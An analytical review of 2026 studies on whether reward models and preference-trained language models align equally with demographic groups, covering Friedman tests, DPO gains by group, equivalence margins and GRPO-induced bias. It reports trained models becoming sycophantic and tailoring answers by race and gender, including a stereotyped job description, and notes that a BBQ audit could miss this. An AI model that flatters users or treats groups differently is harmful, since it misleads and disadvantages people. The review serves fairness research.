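The choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of group. Yang analysed a second dataset, PRISM, with a different distance measure, and found that alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the groups tended to rank in a similar order across models. On OpinionQA, the models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the groups' ranks differed significantly (Friedman test statistic = 295.7, p < 0.001).

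A Friedman test ranks the 60 groups within each model and checks whether some groups rank consistently high or low. With seven models, the statistic would average about 59 if the rankings were random and would be 7 × 59, or 413, if all the models ranked the groups identically. Yang's result is 0.716 of that maximum, which implies an average rank correlation between models of

$$\frac{7 \times 0.716 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

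Yang also reports this correlation, so the two figures express the same finding. The appendix gives the same Friedman statistic for PRISM, which is probably a copying error. The p-value may also overstate the evidence, because the test treats the seven models as independent, although three came from one project, OpenAssistant.

Neither figure depends on the size of the gaps. If all seven models had an alignment of 0.850 with one group, 0.849 with another and 0.848 with a third, the Friedman test would give p < 0.001, just as it would if the alignments were 0.85, 0.65 and 0.45. Yang's test is good evidence that the reward models do not agree equally with every group, but it cannot show whether the differences are large enough to matter.

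Yang argues that relative alignment matters because preference training depends on rankings, not absolute scores. But preference training uses rankings of answers to a prompt, while the Friedman test ranks groups of people. How badly a model represents a group depends on how far the model's opinions are from the group's, and a group ranked 60th may be represented only slightly worse than the group ranked first.

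The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because they depend partly on how spread out each model's scores are. Suppose 60% of a group choose "yes" and 40% choose "no". A reward model that scores "yes" one point higher than "no" has an implied split of 73% to 27% and an alignment of 0.87. Another model that also prefers "yes", but by ten points, has an implied split of nearly 100% to 0% and an alignment of 0.60.

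Yang considered effect size when testing whether describing a demographic group in the prompt moved a reward model's opinions closer to that group's. Three kinds of description had statistically significant effects (p < 0.001), but the effect sizes were only 0.064 to 0.148, and Yang concluded that such prompts do not reliably improve alignment.

### Improvement from training

Developers can also train a model to represent a particular group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 groups with four language models. They turned survey questions into conversational prompts and wrote replies that argued for each possible answer. For each group, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer. They then trained a separate version of each model for each group with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred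 and rejected replies without a separate reward model. They used the same training questions and the same number of pairs for groups they compared.

The researchers tested the trained models on about 265 new questions, counting how often a model favoured the group's most common answer. Averaged over the four models, this share rose from 40.5% to 53.4% for Democrats and from 34.9% to 41.7% for Republicans. Every group gained, but not equally:

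| Groups compared | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval | Models with a difference in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat over Republican | 6.1 | 1.3 to 11.4 | 4 of 4 |
| Female over male | 6.3 | 2.5 to 9.9 | 4 of 4 |
| Never married over married or partnered | 3.6 | 0.1 to 6.7 | 3 of 4 |
| Never married over previously married | 2.4 | −1.2 to 5.8 | 4 of 4 |
| Previously married over married or partnered | 1.2 | −1.9 to 4.3 | 3 of 4 |
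| College graduates over high school or less | 1.2 | −3.4 to 5.9 | 1 of 4 |
| Some college over high school or less | 0.9 | −2.8 to 4.8 | 3 of 4 |
| College graduates over some college | 0.4 | −3.4 to 4.3 | 1 of 4 |
| Low income over high | 2.4 | −2.3 to 6.1 | 3 of 4 |
| Low income over middle | 2.1 | −1.4 to 5.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Middle income over high | 0.3 | −3.2 to 3.4 | 2 of 4 |

The intervals for the first three comparisons exclude zero, although only the difference between women and men would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 11. None of the education or income intervals excludes zero. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe the order of those groups as a trend that their data do not establish.

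The results do not show that training benefited people of different incomes equally. The data are compatible with no gap between low- and high-income people, but the interval also extends to a 6.1-point advantage for low-income people. That is as large as the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the researchers report as a finding. All four models also gained more for low-income than for middle-income people.

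The average gain across all groups was about 7.3 points, so a five-point equivalence margin would allow one group to gain roughly twice as much as another. A two-point margin is easier to defend, but no education or income comparison could have met it, because the 90% intervals for these comparisons extend about 2.8 to 3.9 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the true gaps were zero, the study would have needed roughly 1,600 to 3,200 test questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points, and the survey data contain only 1,506 questions in total.

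Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs. Adding more questions would not remove that uncertainty. Any claim of equal gains is therefore harder to support than it appears from the table.

The researchers caution that "unequal gain is not, by itself, unfairness". Before training, the models matched men's most common answers slightly more often than women's (40.8% and 39.0%). Equal gains would have preserved that gap, so they would not necessarily have been fair. Women would have had to gain about two points more than men for the groups to end with equal agreement. After training, the figures were 43.6% for men and 48.2% for women.

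Zhao and colleagues also measured side effects on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used seven measures, some of which rose while others fell. Nine of the 52 versions trained with DPO had an average shift of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, even though at least one measure moved by more than one standard deviation. An auditor who set a margin only for the average would have missed these changes.

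### The same answer for different people

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied whether a reward model scores an answer differently depending on who asked. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as female or male. They used 1,737 pairs where they judged that the difference should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and had Skywork, an open reward model, score each answer under both versions. They compared only answers that fit both versions without rewording.

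On average, the same answer scored 0.243 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, and 0.236 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one. Demir and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these averages. But the score was higher under the white prompt in 69% of the comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%, which would be very unlikely by chance with this many prompts.

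The size of the difference depended on which prompt the answer was originally written for:

| | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt | Constant shift | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The constant shift is the average of the two differences, and it favours white and male prompts regardless of the answer. The own-prompt bonus is half the gap between the two differences, and it measures the extra score an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. The researchers interpret this bonus as a preference for answers tailored to the group in the prompt.

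The constant shift is larger, but it has no effect on the training method they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO generates several answers to one prompt and gives each a training signal of

$$\frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If every answer to a prompt scores 0.24 points higher, the mean rises by 0.24 too, and the signal stays the same.

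The own-prompt bonus does not cancel, because some answers to a prompt are more tailored than others. If 16 answers are equally good and eight of them earn a bonus of 0.09, the mean rises by 0.045 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so the tailored answers get a signal of +1 and the others −1. A bonus of 9 points would produce the same signal. Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect, but the bonus can still push the model towards tailoring throughout training.

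The constant shift of 0.24 points would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score as training examples. If 10% of answers pass the cut-off under white prompts, only about 8% of the same answers would pass under Black prompts. Whether the shift is practically significant therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores.

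Demir and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO taught the model to answer the two groups differently. Under each group's prompt, they compared the scores of answers written for that group with the scores of answers written for the other group, swapping words such as "he" and "she" where necessary. The scores were about the same at the start but had separated after 1,000 training steps. Three language models used as judges also rated this version lowest for consistency of substance, tone and assumed ability, and for avoiding unnecessary comments about race or gender.

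The four remedies the researchers tried all slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. For example, a model trained with one of them described the role of a "male change management executive" mainly in terms of strategy and staff, but made gender inclusion a central duty for a "female change management executive".

An auditor using BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, could easily have missed the effect of ordinary GRPO training, because the trained model showed less bias on ambiguous questions than it had before training.

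### Margins on a reward scale

A margin of 0.1 points means little by itself, because reward models use different scales. Song and colleagues define a reward model as fair if groups' average scores differ by no more than $\epsilon$, but do not give $\epsilon$ a value. They tested eight reward models on summaries of scientific papers, treating the authors' eight fields as occupational groups. Every model's average scores differed significantly between fields.

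To compare the sizes of these differences, they divided the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields by the average score. The results ranged from 9.78% to 262.89%, except for one model at −111.52%, which had a negative result because its average score was negative. This measure depends on where zero falls on the scale. If two groups average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the mean, but adding 10 points to every score reduces it to 9% without changing how the model ranks answers.

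Song and colleagues also compared scores for different prompts, since each paper had its own title. If a reward model is trained only on choices between answers to the same prompt, score differences between prompts may be constant shifts that have no effect on later training. Their significance test cannot distinguish these shifts from differences that do affect training. Dividing the differences by a standard deviation would remove the dependence on where the scale's zero lies, but it would not solve this problem and would have the same difficulties as other standardised margins.

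A better unit is the probability that people prefer one answer to another, because it means the same thing for every reward model whose probabilities are accurate. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) state their tolerances in this unit in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They train a reward model so that the average probability it gives to the answer people preferred differs between groups by no more than a set amount.

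However, Choi and colleagues use the tolerance as a constraint during training, not as the margin in an equivalence test. For their language models, they report how much the disparity fell but not how much remained. They also present a proof that a language model trained with their reward model is at most slightly less fair than one trained with an ordinary reward model, but this does not establish that the final model's disparity is within any margin.

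None of these five studies of preference training runs an equivalence test between groups. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses TOST after preference training, but it compares the sound quality produced by two models. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses TOST to compare groups, with margins taken from regulators' guidance, but it concerns prices.

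Demir and colleagues' data would be suitable for such a test. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an own-prompt bonus of 0.09 implies that people would prefer the tailored one of two otherwise equal answers about 52% of the time. The gender bonus of 0.15 implies about 54%. If the margin allowed at most 52%, the bonus could be no larger than 0.08 points, and both estimates would be outside it. If the margin allowed 55%, the limit would be 0.20 points, and both estimates would be inside it, so the result would depend on their confidence intervals.

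Even a passing result would apply only to the reward model before training. After training with the most successful of the four methods, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group. These differences correspond to preference rates of about 60% to 73%. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot treats groups alike therefore needs to set a margin for the trained model's answers and test those answers against it.
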